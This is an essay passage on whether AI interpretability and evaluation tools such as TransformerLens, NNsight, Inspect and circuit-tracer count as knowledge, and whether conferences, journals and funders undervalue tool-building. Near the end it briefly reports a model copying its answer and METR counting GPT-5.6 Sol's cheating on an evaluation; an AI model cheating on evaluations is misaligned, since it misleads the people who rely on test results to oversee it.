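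Attribution graphs can fail to meet the ideal of connection. When Faraday's motor ran, anyone could see that it did what he wanted, because its whole job was to make the wire go round. A graph's job is to show how a model reached its answer, and it looks the same whether or not it succeeds. Evidence of its connection to the model has to come from outside the graph, for example from an intervention whose result could have contradicted it. Until somebody supplies that evidence, a graph has about the same standing as an untested hypothesis. Baird should accept this comparison, since he wants instruments and theories treated as equals, and few people would call an untested theory knowledge. So the claim that the tool is itself knowledge fails for attribution graphs in general, though parts of particular graphs have passed tests.

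The claim that a tool records what its makers could state holds for circuit-tracer's code but not for the transcoders it uses. The code sets out how to calculate an edge and what to hold fixed, and the error nodes mark where the explanation is incomplete. Nobody stated or chose the transcoders' millions of features. Training produced them by reducing errors step by step, which makes them uncomfortably similar to the spider's web. The features' labels are statements, but users add them afterwards and some are wrong.

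This work certainly involves know-how, but much of it stays with the researchers. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough, and they describe their choice of how hard to push a feature as partly ad hoc. Someone who downloads circuit-tracer can use it to group and push features, but doesn't get the researchers' experience of doing so.

The modest claim that the tool helps people gain knowledge is the easiest to defend. Ameisen and colleagues say they mostly use graphs to generate hypotheses. The graph for 36 + 59 suggested separate paths, and the experiments on Haiku gave people a reason to believe those paths existed. Without the graph, the researchers would have had to guess which of millions of features to suppress.

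An influence function can support a stronger claim, because it estimates something that people could find out without it. They could work out what the average would be without the hot sensor, or how a language model would differ without one of its training documents, at least as an average over many training runs. This allowed Bae and colleagues to discover that the formula was measuring something slightly different, and to identify what it was. People can state and test the formula and the conditions under which it works, so these are knowledge, even if the scores for a 52-billion-parameter model must still be taken partly on trust.

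Nobody has yet described an experiment that would settle whether a whole attribution graph is right. An intervention tests a few of the graph's paths at a time, and two different graphs can predict the same result.

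## Do reviewers and funders undervalue tool-building?

Many people think toolmakers who have found something out are unlikely to convince reviewers and funders that it counts. *Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS)* (2017), an account of that journal's first year, complains that normal publishing and citation practices don't treat software as a "first-class research output", and that researchers who develop it therefore face "critical career barriers". This may well be true, but the paper doesn't measure it.

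Some tools deserve little credit, so showing that toolmakers get little doesn't prove that reviewers and funders undervalue their work. The best test would take tools and findings of about equal merit and compare how often reviewers accept them and funders pay for them. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety tools. The existing evidence is less direct, and the easiest part to check is the instructions that reviewers receive.

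### What conferences tell their reviewers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large, peer-reviewed annual conferences. One of these, NeurIPS, has a main track for most research and a second track for datasets and evaluations. NeurIPS (2026) has renamed the second track from Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets, and now describes evaluation as "a scientific object in its own right", which researchers can study, test and improve. Submissions to this track don't have to introduce a new model or beat an older result.

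In its call for papers, NeurIPS defines evaluation to include tools, along with the processes, datasets, benchmarks and practices people use to "test, stress-test, audit, compare, and interpret" AI systems. Authors pick one of eight contribution types, and reviewers adapt the usual criteria to fit it.

One of the eight types covers evaluation tools, frameworks and infrastructure. NeurIPS tells reviewers to judge a tool's quality by whether it is usable, well documented and robust, "not just a demo". The paper is clear if users can install, run and extend the tool on their own. The tool is significant if it fills a genuine gap and many people might adopt it, and original if its design goes meaningfully beyond existing ones. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reject a tool paper that comes without code unless its authors have a convincing reason.

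A reviewer could accept a harness like Inspect because it works well, has a new design and fills a gap, without having to ask what its makers learned about AI models by building it. This standard is more generous than many toolmakers would expect.

It is less clear where an interpretability library belongs. TransformerLens helps people interpret models, and the call for papers includes interpreting in evaluation. But the announcement of the new track ties evaluation to "making evaluative claims" about AI systems, and a researcher studying how a network does addition isn't necessarily making one. The choice matters because authors can't submit the same paper to two tracks or move it later, and NeurIPS warns that it may reject irrelevant papers without review.

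NeurIPS publishes papers from its main and evaluation tracks in the same proceedings and says it aims to review them equally strictly. The evaluation track therefore isn't formally second-class, but hiring committees may still see it that way.

The track has also switched to double-blind review by default, where authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. This is awkward for established software, because the best evidence that a library fills a gap is that many people use it, but a reviewer who learns which library it is can probably work out who wrote it. NeurIPS accepts that some benchmarks built on existing code can't be fully anonymous, and asks their authors to anonymize them as best they can.

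The main review form for ICML, another leading conference, has no separate criteria for software. ICML (2026) asks reviewers to rate every paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. It tells them that an original paper needn't introduce an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". A paper can count as significant because it improves practice in machine learning or because others are likely to build on it.

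A widely used library should do well on significance, but reviewers could disagree about its originality. If Dumas submitted nnterp, one reviewer might count its common naming scheme as a new insight, while another might see only someone else's library with the parts renamed. ICML's instructions lean towards the first view but leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

ICLR, the third large conference, also lists "infrastructure, software libraries, hardware" among its subjects, according to the copy of its call for papers in MyHuiban's *Conference Information* (2025). The journal TMLR has an unusually low bar for importance. Its *Acceptance Criteria* requires that some of the journal's readers would be interested in a paper's findings, and a reviewer who isn't sure should generally assume that they would. A paper that only announces a tool could still fall short, because the criterion refers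 to findings.

### Journals for software

The Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) has had a track for open-source software since the 2000s. The plan came out of a workshop at NeurIPS (then NIPS). *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), a blog post by someone who helped draft the plan, explains that resources follow academic recognition and citation, so software needed a form that people could review and cite. This worry about credit for software predates TransformerLens by about 15 years.

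JMLR's *Machine Learning Open Source Software* track asks for the code and a description of up to four pages. The method may already be published, because JMLR says it wants to honour the effort of turning a method into usable software. Reviewers consider whether the contribution is new and significant, how it compares with earlier programs, how good the documentation is, and how easily other developers can join in. They expect automated tests to cover close to 100% of the code. They also look for an active user community, for example in the number of developers or GitHub stars. A submission doesn't strictly have to meet every criterion.

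The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) goes further and reviews mostly the software. JOSS's submission rules require a paper of 250 to 1,000 words that does not focus on new research results. Two or more reviewers examine the software in a public discussion on GitHub. JOSS also considers large additions to existing packages, so people can get credit for improving a library they didn't start.

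For about five years, JOSS also required "substantial scholarly effort", which it took to mean at least three months of work by one person. Editors could consider the project's age, number of contributors and lines of code. They usually questioned submissions under 1,000 lines and rejected those under 300 without review.

In January 2026 JOSS moved away from measuring effort. Smith (2026) explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that a program that once took three months to write can sometimes take three days, or even three hours, with AI. The number of lines of code therefore no longer shows how much work went into a program. Submissions to JOSS now need evidence that the software matters to research, an account of the main design decisions and the alternatives, and a record of open development. Smith says the software's most valuable contribution is often "the conceptual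 framework it embodies" rather than the code.

This is close to asking what the makers learned and whether others can learn it too. It should suit a small library like nnterp, whose main contribution is a good design. Tools that a company or laboratory builds in private and then releases face a harder test, because JOSS now requires at least six months of public development before they can apply. JOSS's *Review criteria* allow editors to reject a submission early if its code became public only days before.

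JOSS is also one of the few places where outsiders can see why a venue turned software down. In one case, the editors rejected a package because it didn't meet the effort requirement. Its developers copied the decision into a note in their project's task list, *Argue agains rejection by JOSS and file this*, and discussed whether to appeal or try another journal. The package apparently had nothing to do with AI, and the case shows only that a journal founded to give software credit still rejects some packages.

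The rules of these conferences and journals are strong evidence against one version of the complaint, that machine learning has no place to publish a tool. But they don't show how often reviewers accept tools, or how much a paper in a software journal helps someone applying for a job.

### Where the safety tools appeared

The best-known safety tools reached the public in quite different ways:

| Tool | Type | Form in which it appeared |
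|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | interpretability library | code repository, 2022 |
| baukit | interpretability library | code repository, 2022 |
| pyvene | interpretability library | preprint, 2024, and a conference's system demonstrations |
| NNsight, with NDIF | interpretability library and service | main proceedings of ICLR 2025 |
| lm-eval | evaluation harness | preprint, 2024 |
| Inspect | evaluation harness | software and documentation from a government institute |
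| circuit-tracer | attribution tool | code released in 2025, and a paper by its developers |

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for reviewers to accept it. A system demonstrations track is for showing working software, and its papers are usually shorter than those in the main programme.

The table seems at first to support the complaint. Most other libraries are compared with TransformerLens, yet researchers cite it as a code repository. NNsight is the only tool in the table that appears in the main proceedings of one of the three large conferences.

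But the table doesn't show that reviewers rejected the other tools. The developers of TransformerLens may never have submitted a paper about it. UK AISI staff don't need a conference paper to get people to use Inspect, and writing one would take time away from the software. Someone who releases a tool without a paper may be avoiding unfair reviewers, or may prefer to spend the time on other work.

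The NNsight paper is the clearest example of a tool paper getting into the main proceedings. Besides describing the library, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the interpretability literature, presented a new way of separating the design of an experiment from the software that runs the model, and compared their system's performance with that of earlier ones. A reviewer with no interest in software could have accepted the paper for its survey or its architecture, so its acceptance doesn't show that the tool alone would have been enough.

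*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), the paper on lm-eval, is similar. It draws on three years of experience to describe common problems in testing language models, then gives advice on dealing with them, and only then presents the harness. Perhaps Biderman and colleagues expected readers to value the lessons more than the code, or perhaps the lessons were more important. Either way, the paper is easy to credit because it states in words what the developers learned.

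We could learn more from rejected submissions, though most of them are hidden. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of accepted papers, but they publish reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. If reviewers reject a tool paper, the tool may remain online in a repository with no sign that anyone submitted a paper about it.

Nobody seems to have collected reviewers' objections to papers about safety tools, so any account of their motives is a guess. Reviewers may be prejudiced against tools and think that a tool isn't research, or they may just think that a particular tool was badly tested or did nothing an older one couldn't do.

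### How researchers treat software

The evidence is better for software that accompanies ordinary papers. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, searched the papers accepted by ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 for links to code on GitHub. They found 1,008 repositories for ICML, 898 for ICLR and 1,568 for NeurIPS, and checked each for files that suggest good engineering.

At ICML, 95% of the repositories had a README file, which introduces a project to new users, but only about half had a licence. Without a licence, GitHub's terms let other people view the code and copy it on the site, but give them no general right to use it. About 39% had one of the two standard files listing the other software the code needs, although some projects list it elsewhere. Across the three conferences, about 80% of authors hadn't packaged their code for easy installation, and few had automated tests.

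These figures are rough. Wolter and Veeramacheneni looked at the repositories in 2025, and the contents may have changed since reviewers read the papers. Their search relied on particular file names, so it missed tests stored under unusual names, and a folder called "tests" may contain very little. But about half the code was missing a licence, which takes minutes to add, so the general picture is probably right.

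The figures show that researchers could get a paper accepted without putting much work into its software. If reviewers had insisted on licences and tests, far more of the accepted papers would have had them. Wolter and Veeramacheneni suggest that reviewers ask about them more often, but with an open mind, since a strict rule might lead some authors to withhold their code. They also accept that testing takes time and that a group that skips it can publish sooner than its rivals.

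The study suggests that careful engineering earns little reward in ordinary papers, and the people who write those papers are often the same people who build tools. But it isn't quite evidence that reviewers undervalue tools. Most of these repositories probably support a paper about something else, such as a new training method, and were never meant as tools for other people. A reviewer can reasonably accept such a paper with untidy code and still think highly of a good library.

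The study also shows that written requests can have little effect. NeurIPS asks authors to include a licence, yet its papers had the lowest share of repositories with one. It also asks for the files that list required software, and its papers did no better on those than ICML's or ICLR's. This is a reason to be cautious about the new contribution type for evaluation tools, since reviewers may go on judging tool papers as they did before.

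Developers can also earn credit through citations, even for software that has no paper. In their paper on eDIF, the European pilot of NDIF, Heithoff and colleagues cite the GitHub repositories for TransformerLens and baukit, listing authors and a year. They also cite the general-purpose programs that monitored their server. One reference list can't show how many other researchers use TransformerLens without citing it.

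The form of a citation also affects who gets credit. Heithoff and colleagues credit TransformerLens to Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, with the date 2022. That was accurate, but a citation in the same form today would leave out Jonah Larson, now the main maintainer. Citations to a paper have the same weakness because its author list is fixed at publication, so they credit the people who start a project better than those who maintain it.

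### Who pays for the tools

Funders do pay for some safety tools. The US National Science Foundation made an award for NDIF, the service that runs NNsight experiments on large models, and the UK government pays for Inspect through UK AISI. Companies also contribute. For example, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme developed circuit-tracer.

It is harder to tell whether funders pay enough, and for the right things. Grants to build a software library, to maintain it and to do research with it are different, and the building grant can easily run out before the library is much use to anyone. The terms of a grant matter as much as the amount, since two years of salary for a maintainer may do more for a library than a larger sum restricted to new features.

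eDIF shows in some detail how a small project gets by. The pilot was part of a master's programme, and its team ran the service mainly on one server in Ansbach. Another German university, in Erlangen and Nuremberg, let them try the system on its own computers without a formal agreement. This was generous, but a service that depends on favours is hard to plan around.

There was clearly some demand for the service. The team chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants, partly by whether their experiments would run on the available hardware. About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, and another third estimated 30–50%. Everyone who gave feedback wanted to keep using it.

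Heithoff and colleagues say that participation in the feedback was relatively low, and report that 83.3% of participants had worked the service into their research at least partly. Since no more than 16 people answered, that must mean five out of six or ten out of twelve. These people had applied for free access and chosen to reply, so they were also likely to be enthusiastic. A funder would have reason to think the service useful to its users, but couldn't work out from these answers how much time it would save researchers in general.

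After the pilot, the institutions involved agreed to keep the server running for selected users. The team was also negotiating for access to better hardware at Heilbronn University and had begun talking to possible funders. The only grant proposals it reports submitting are for an interface that would let people run experiments with little or no programming.

A new interface is a sensible thing to want. Users rated this kind of interface 4 out of 5 on average for relevance, and all of them thought it could make the service easier for beginners. But it won't fix the freezes and slow downloads. The team may have applied for what it most wanted to build, or for what it thought funders would support. In the second case, funders' preferences affected the project before any funder saw a proposal.

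### Comparing tools with other papers

A few rejected tool papers are weak evidence that reviewers undervalue tools, because most papers are rejected. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. At that rate, a researcher who submitted five unrelated tool papers would have about a 20% chance of having all five rejected (0.726⁵ ≈ 0.20), even if reviewers treated tool papers like any others. To show a bias, someone would have to compare the rejection rate of tool papers with that of other papers.

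Even the normal acceptance rate depends on which submissions we count. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the ICLR submissions, and ICLR rejected 779 more without review for breaking its rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted about 39%. If toolmakers withdraw more often than others after lukewarm reviews, a comparison based only on papers with decisions would hide some of the difference in how often their papers get in.

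Detecting a moderate bias against tool papers requires a large sample. If reviewers accepted 20% of tool papers and 27.4% of papers in general, a researcher would need about 270 tool papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. There are too few well-known safety tools to supply that many papers, but she could include machine learning software of all kinds.

Much of the data needed to answer this question already exists. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) analyses 28,358 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with their reviews, the authors' replies and the final decisions. Its research questions include whether it helps to submit early, post the paper online first or provide information that helps others reproduce the results, but none concerns whether the contribution is a tool. If one submission in a hundred were mainly about software, there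 would be about 280 of them, just enough to study.

Somebody would have to read the papers and label them, preferably without knowing the decisions. The researcher would then have to compare each tool paper with other papers in its own area, because tool papers may differ from the rest in subject as well as in kind. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) states the problem in its title. If tool papers cluster in areas where reviewers score all papers low, they will look undervalued even if reviewers treat them the same as other papers in those areas.

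She would also have to account for merit. Tool papers might do worse because reviewers undervalue them, or because more of them are weak. To separate the two, she could ask experts to rate the tools some years later, or count how many people came to use them. Neither measure is perfect, since a conference paper brings a tool more users, and a rejected tool might have become popular if reviewers had accepted it.

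NeurIPS could make this easier to check by publishing the number of submissions and acceptances for each type of contribution in its Evaluations and Datasets Track. Authors in that track now state their contribution type, so the organisers already have the labels. The first decisions under the new rules were due on 24 September 2026. Anyone could then see whether evaluation tools were accepted less often than benchmarks or audits. The figures would leave out interpretability libraries submitted to the main track and tools whose makers never submitted a paper.

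For funders, the equivalent would be a list of both funded and rejected proposals, each marked as building, maintaining or using a tool. A list of grants alone has the same weakness as the table of safety tools, because it includes only accepted projects.

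## Why might tool-building be undervalued, and when is a low valuation fair?

Nobody has measured whether reviewers and funders undervalue safety tools, so the proposed explanations may be for something that doesn't happen. They are still worth comparing because they call for different remedies. Reviewers would have to change their minds if the cause is a mistaken idea of knowledge, but if it is a lack of money for maintenance, a funder could fix it without persuading anyone. Most people who have proposed explanations were writing about laboratory instruments, datasets or research software in general.

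### A preference for theory

Baird attributes the undervaluing of tool-building to text bias. He traces this bias to Plato, who thought knowledge belonged to an unchanging realm of ideas and not to the material world, where things decay. He also finds it in modern writers who describe scientists as "ascending" from the world to talk about the world. This metaphor ranks words above things, so someone who builds a device and says little about it seems to have left the work half done.

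Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, give a similar explanation for why engineering has lower standing than science. What works in engineering depends on the circumstances, there is usually more than one good solution, and solutions go out of date. They think dataset builders have lower standing than model builders for much the same reasons. All of this is true of software libraries too.

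Text bias explains why philosophers undervalue tools better than it explains why machine learning reviewers do. Baird quotes the historian Derek de Solla Price, who called virtually all philosophers of science "born-again theoreticians instead of bench scientists". But reviewers of safety tools mostly write code themselves, and Hutchinson and colleagues complain that their field heavily rewards new algorithms that do well on a benchmark. Reviewers don't share Plato's prejudice if they admire an algorithm because it works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

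If a preference for theory were the main reason toolmakers get little credit, they should get more in fields that care less about theory. Pitt (2005) names chemistry as such a field, since chemists are often more interested in making new substances. Saunderson won an award for the Dow spectrometer in 1952, but it was the Willard H. Dow Memorial Award, and he had built the instrument for Dow. A proper comparison between fields would need many more cases.

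### Novelty

Conference reviewers look for novelty, which makes sense for claims because the first paper to establish one usually adds much more than the second. A software library, however, often becomes more useful as it ages. Its users want each version to give the same results as the last and to keep the names they have already learned. When TransformerLens's maintainers replaced its central design, they kept the old names working, but a reviewer looking for novelty would give them no credit for that.

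A benchmark dataset also becomes more valuable each time researchers use it, because there is one more result to compare with. Hutchinson and colleagues call this a "comedy of the commons", the opposite of a shared pasture ruined by overgrazing. Yet they wrote in 2021 that papers solely about datasets rarely got through review at the leading venues. NeurIPS now has a track for such papers, so if the demand for novelty was the obstacle, organisers can at least partly remove it by changing the rules.

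Replications aren't novel either, so if this explanation is right, they should do about as badly as tools. Tool papers that also report a new finding should do better than those that don't. The papers on NNsight and lm-eval fit this, since each offered more than software, but they might also have been stronger in other ways. The reviews would be better evidence. If most reviewers who reject tool papers complain about poor testing and few about a lack of novelty, the explanation is wrong.

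### Trusted tools drop out of sight

People stop looking inside an instrument once they trust it. Baird says that making a phenomenon stable enough to become a black box "is hard work", but his diagram of the Dow spectrometer leaves that work out. The symbol C₁ stands for the condenser that stores the charge from the zinc tube. A reader can tell what the condenser does, but not what it looks like or that the engineers had to develop a new kind because the ones on sale leaked.

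Software tools are often built on other tools. The Murano toolkit, for example, is built on three other libraries, but someone who uses it may cite only Murano. Sochat (2024), in *Infrastructure Engineering*, describes an attempt to score research software by counting the programs that depend on it as well as direct citations. The highest-scoring libraries did basic jobs such as reading data files, numerical analysis, plotting and testing. Researchers often don't cite these libraries, though most of their other software would not run without them.

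Hutchinson and colleagues see the same pattern inside companies, where people credit the product and notice the testing frameworks and data centres behind it only when something fails. They also describe a vicious circle for datasets. Once everyone accepts a benchmark as a fixed standard, researchers document the algorithms they measure with it but neglect the benchmark. The poorly documented dataset then looks like less of an achievement, so people put even less work into documenting it.

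Overlooking tools affects safety as well as careers, because researchers rarely check software they don't notice. When Hugging Face changed what a model's layers return, old patching code began to pick out the wrong numbers, and the cause was in code that many researchers had no reason to read.

However, many trusted instruments remain visible. The Hubble telescope is famous, researchers regularly cite TransformerLens, and the team that set up eDIF even cited the programs that monitored its server. Tools may be overlooked more because other tools are built on top of them than because people trust them. Someone could test this by comparing how many projects use a library in their code with how many papers cite it. If the proportion of users who cite a library doesn't fall as other tools are built on top of it, this explanation is wrong.

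### Credit comes once, but maintenance continues

Unlike a paper, which is more or less finished when it is published, a software library needs work for as long as people use it. But most of the credit comes when the library is first announced. Sochat says research software engineers, who write software for scientists, adopted the academic habit of judging work by its publications. A scientist who keeps maintaining a program after the paper is out has less time for the new papers that would advance her career.

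Sochat cites a small study of about 5,000 research software projects. After 14 months, developers were still working on only 20% of them. After 40 months, 63 projects were left, or about 1.3%.

The same thing happened with physical instruments. In 1882 the physicist Henry Rowland developed a machine for ruling the fine lines of a diffraction grating, the part of a spectrograph that spreads out the light, and he became famous for his gratings. His successor at Johns Hopkins, R. W. Wood, was still using the machine in the 1930s and 1940s, and Baird says the gratings made there were the best in the world. By then a technician called Wilbur Perry ruled them and maintained the machinery. We know about him partly because he sent friendly postcards to Baird's father, who needed the gratings for his company.

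The 5,000 projects may have stopped for other reasons. Many were probably written for a single paper and were no longer needed. Over half of the 63 survivors got their main support from a foundation, a grant or a national laboratory. This suggests that money keeps software maintained, but Sochat can't say whether the funding made these projects valuable or their value attracted the funding. Comparing libraries with similar numbers of users, some with paid maintainers and some without, would help. If both groups were abandoned at the same rate, a lack of reward would not explain why projects stop.

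### Who pays for a shared tool?

Free software is what economists call a public good. People can use it without paying, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Suppose 100 laboratories use a software library that costs $100,000 a year to maintain and saves each of them $3,000 a year. If each paid $1,000, they would cover the cost and each be $2,000 better off. But if one laboratory doesn't pay, the budget falls by only 1%. If the library then becomes 1% less useful, that laboratory loses $30 and keeps $1,000. Every other laboratory can make the same calculation, and then nobody pays.

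Hocquet and colleagues point out that science has long had established ways to fund telescopes but does not yet have them for software. They argue that programs that simulate networks of nerve cells, for example, need collective maintenance funding that lasts far longer than a typical grant, because many research groups depend on the same simulator.

Baird discusses payment in his book's last chapter, "The Gift", and in the earlier article on his father's company. Scientists typically give their articles away, and in return they receive other people's articles and a place in the community. Rowland resented Thomas Edison because, as he saw it, Edison took what science gave him and sold the results. Baird thinks that if instruments are knowledge, they should circulate as gifts too. But every copy of an instrument costs money to make, so somebody has to sell the copies.

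Baird Associates tried to give some of its work away and charge for the rest. In the second half of 1936 its budget was $1,582 short, even though two of the founders put in their salaries from other jobs. In 1938 it delivered a spectrograph to the US Bureau of Mines for $1,260 more than the direct costs, but this was still a loss once it counted the cost of setting up the workshop. The company did benefit when Morris Slavin of the Bureau, after using the instrument for 18 months, told a conference that gratings were better than prisms for this work. In 1940 the founders had to raise money by selling the first spectrograph they had built. Baird concludes that there is no simple rule for how much to give away and how much to charge.

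Software costs almost nothing to copy, like an article, but is expensive to maintain, like a spectrograph. Some developers pay for maintenance by selling copies. Sales of Q-Chem, a chemistry program, pay for professional developers, but the program is proprietary, and Hocquet and colleagues think open source would be more transparent. Baird also favoured gifts for a reason unrelated to money. According to Borck's summary of the last chapter, Baird thinks knowledge has to circulate freely when an instrument's users are far from its makers. His example of what can otherwise go wrong is the doctors who trusted distorted scanner images.

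Theorems are public goods too, since anyone can use them for free, yet universities hire mathematicians to prove them. When too few people volunteer to pay for a software library, that explains why its maintainers lack money, but not why a hiring committee would think less of them than of people who write papers.

### The sceptical reviewer

A sceptic could accept some of these explanations and still say that most tools get little credit because they deserve little. One complaint is that many of them do the same thing. For example, researchers can study a model's activations with TransformerLens, baukit, pyvene, NNsight or nnterp, among others. Conference organisers have a similar problem with papers. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme. ICML now treats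 all of an author's submissions as earlier work and requires those on related topics to cite and discuss one another.

Reviewers could ask toolmakers to compare their tools with the nearest existing ones, as JMLR's software track already does. Some duplication is useful, because two tools that work differently can check each other, as Hacking's microscopes did, but only if they are independent. Murano can't reveal a fault in NNsight, because it relies on NNsight. TransformerLens used to run its own rewritten copy of each model, which could be wrong but was separate from Hugging Face's code. It now wraps that code, which makes it more faithful but less useful as an independent check.

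The sceptic is also right that few tools have been calibrated against independently known answers, and nobody yet knows how to do this for attribution graphs. This is a good reason to give unchecked tools little credit, and to give a lot of credit to anyone who works out how to check them.

Another complaint is that reviewers can't inspect a large program properly. Even a thousand lines of code can contain more paths than anyone could test. Outsiders who do read the code may concentrate on the wrong things, such as its tidiness, which doesn't settle whether its answers are right. In March 2020 people pressed the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson to publish the code of the model that had helped justify Britain's Covid lockdown. Hocquet and colleagues say that the loudest objections were to how the program was designed, written and documented, and that fewer people attacked the science.

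But a reviewer can judge a tool without reading everything, by running it on cases where she knows the answer and asking people who have used it. Slavin could judge the spectrograph because he had worked with it for 18 months. This suggests that a conference deadline is a poor time to judge a tool, since it may have hardly any users by then. Waiting would give reviewers better evidence, but a toolmaker on a two-year contract might not be able to wait.

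The sceptic's best point is that a tool can be useful without adding to knowledge. Counting a tool's users measures how useful they think it is, and the distorted scanner images were popular too. Hutchinson and colleagues partly answer this by saying that science aims at knowing that something is so, while engineering aims at knowing how to do something, and that people should judge an engineered thing by its purpose. A sceptic can accept that knowing how is a kind of knowledge and still ask what the makers of a particular tool knew how to do that nobody else did. For some tools the answer is nothing. They save people time, which may be worth paying for, but it is fair not to count them as research.

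Tools also age quickly. If only about one project in 80 is still active after 40 months, a committee has reason to treat the average tool as temporary. Sochat says about six of the 63 surviving projects have since become inactive. However, the study measured whether people were still changing the code, and a finished program can be useful for years without changes. Reviewers' low expectations may also be partly self-fulfilling, since fewer people will maintain a tool if they expect no credit for it.

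AI systems have made code easy to write, which is why JOSS stopped judging software by the effort behind it. It is reasonable to give less credit than before for writing it. But AI has made papers easier to write too. Agarwal and colleagues say that generative AI has worsened the flood of submissions that don't advance the field, and ICML may reject low-quality AI-generated papers without review. So the ease of writing code is no reason to prefer papers to tools. It does make checking more important, especially when the same model wrote the program and its tests, because a misunderstanding could easily affect both.

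### What a fair assessment would ask

A reviewer could take the sceptic seriously and still recognise good tools by asking four questions:

1. Does the tool make reliable something that was not?
2. What known answers has somebody checked it against?
3. Which choices does it document?
4. What could others find only with it?

The first question comes from Baird's idea of function. Baird uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's definition of a phenomenon as "what surely will happen to everybody in the living future" who meets certain conditions. By this definition, a program that works only when its author runs it hasn't produced a reliable effect. Baird adds that reliability comes in degrees.

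The fourth question needs a generous reading. It should be about what a researcher could not realistically have found without the tool, because with enough patience she could write code herself to do almost anything a library does.

The library nnterp does well on the first question. It lets researchers use the same names across models while keeping each model's exact behaviour, and experiments written with it kept working when Hugging Face changed the format.

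The answer to the second question is more mixed. A model can pass nnterp's built-in tests and still give misleading readings. Other people provided a better check when Murano, which relies on nnterp, recovered three attention heads that earlier researchers had identified.

Dumas also explains why he wrapped the original code and warns which parts may break. In principle, a patient researcher could make the same findings without nnterp by using NNsight and looking up each model's names. In practice, she would be much less likely to compare dozens of models, and more likely to miss a silent error. The shared names alone would be a convenience, but together with the tests that caught Hugging Face's change on the day it came out, they make nnterp a modest contribution.

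A harness such as Inspect lets a second researcher reliably run an evaluation with the same number of attempts, message limit and scoring rule. But researchers still have to check each evaluation separately against known answers, because Inspect can run a badly designed test perfectly. For example, if a researcher gave the mathematics scorer in Inspect's tutorial some replies that people had already marked, she would soon find that it rejects some correct ones because of their format.

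Inspect does best on the third question, because its logs record the settings and every reply, though not usually the reasons for the settings. The logs also help with the fourth question, because another researcher can use them to notice that a model copied its answer or to recount the results under a different rule, as METR did when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. Other harnesses could keep logs this detailed, so Inspect's makers deserve credit for the design, but not as the only people who could have provided it.

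Suppose somebody writes a script that starts Inspect with a single command and fills in the tutorial's settings. Inspect was already reliable, nobody has checked the script against anything, and the script hides choices that users would otherwise have to make. It doesn't help anyone find anything they couldn't have found without it. Colleagues may be glad to have the script, but it is only a convenience.

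Baird and Pitt could agree on all these answers and still disagree about whether nnterp or Inspect is itself knowledge. They would more likely disagree about a tool that passes only the first question. Davenport's motor ran reliably, and Baird counts it as a contribution to material rather than theoretical knowledge. Pitt would presumably want to see what people did with the motor before agreeing.
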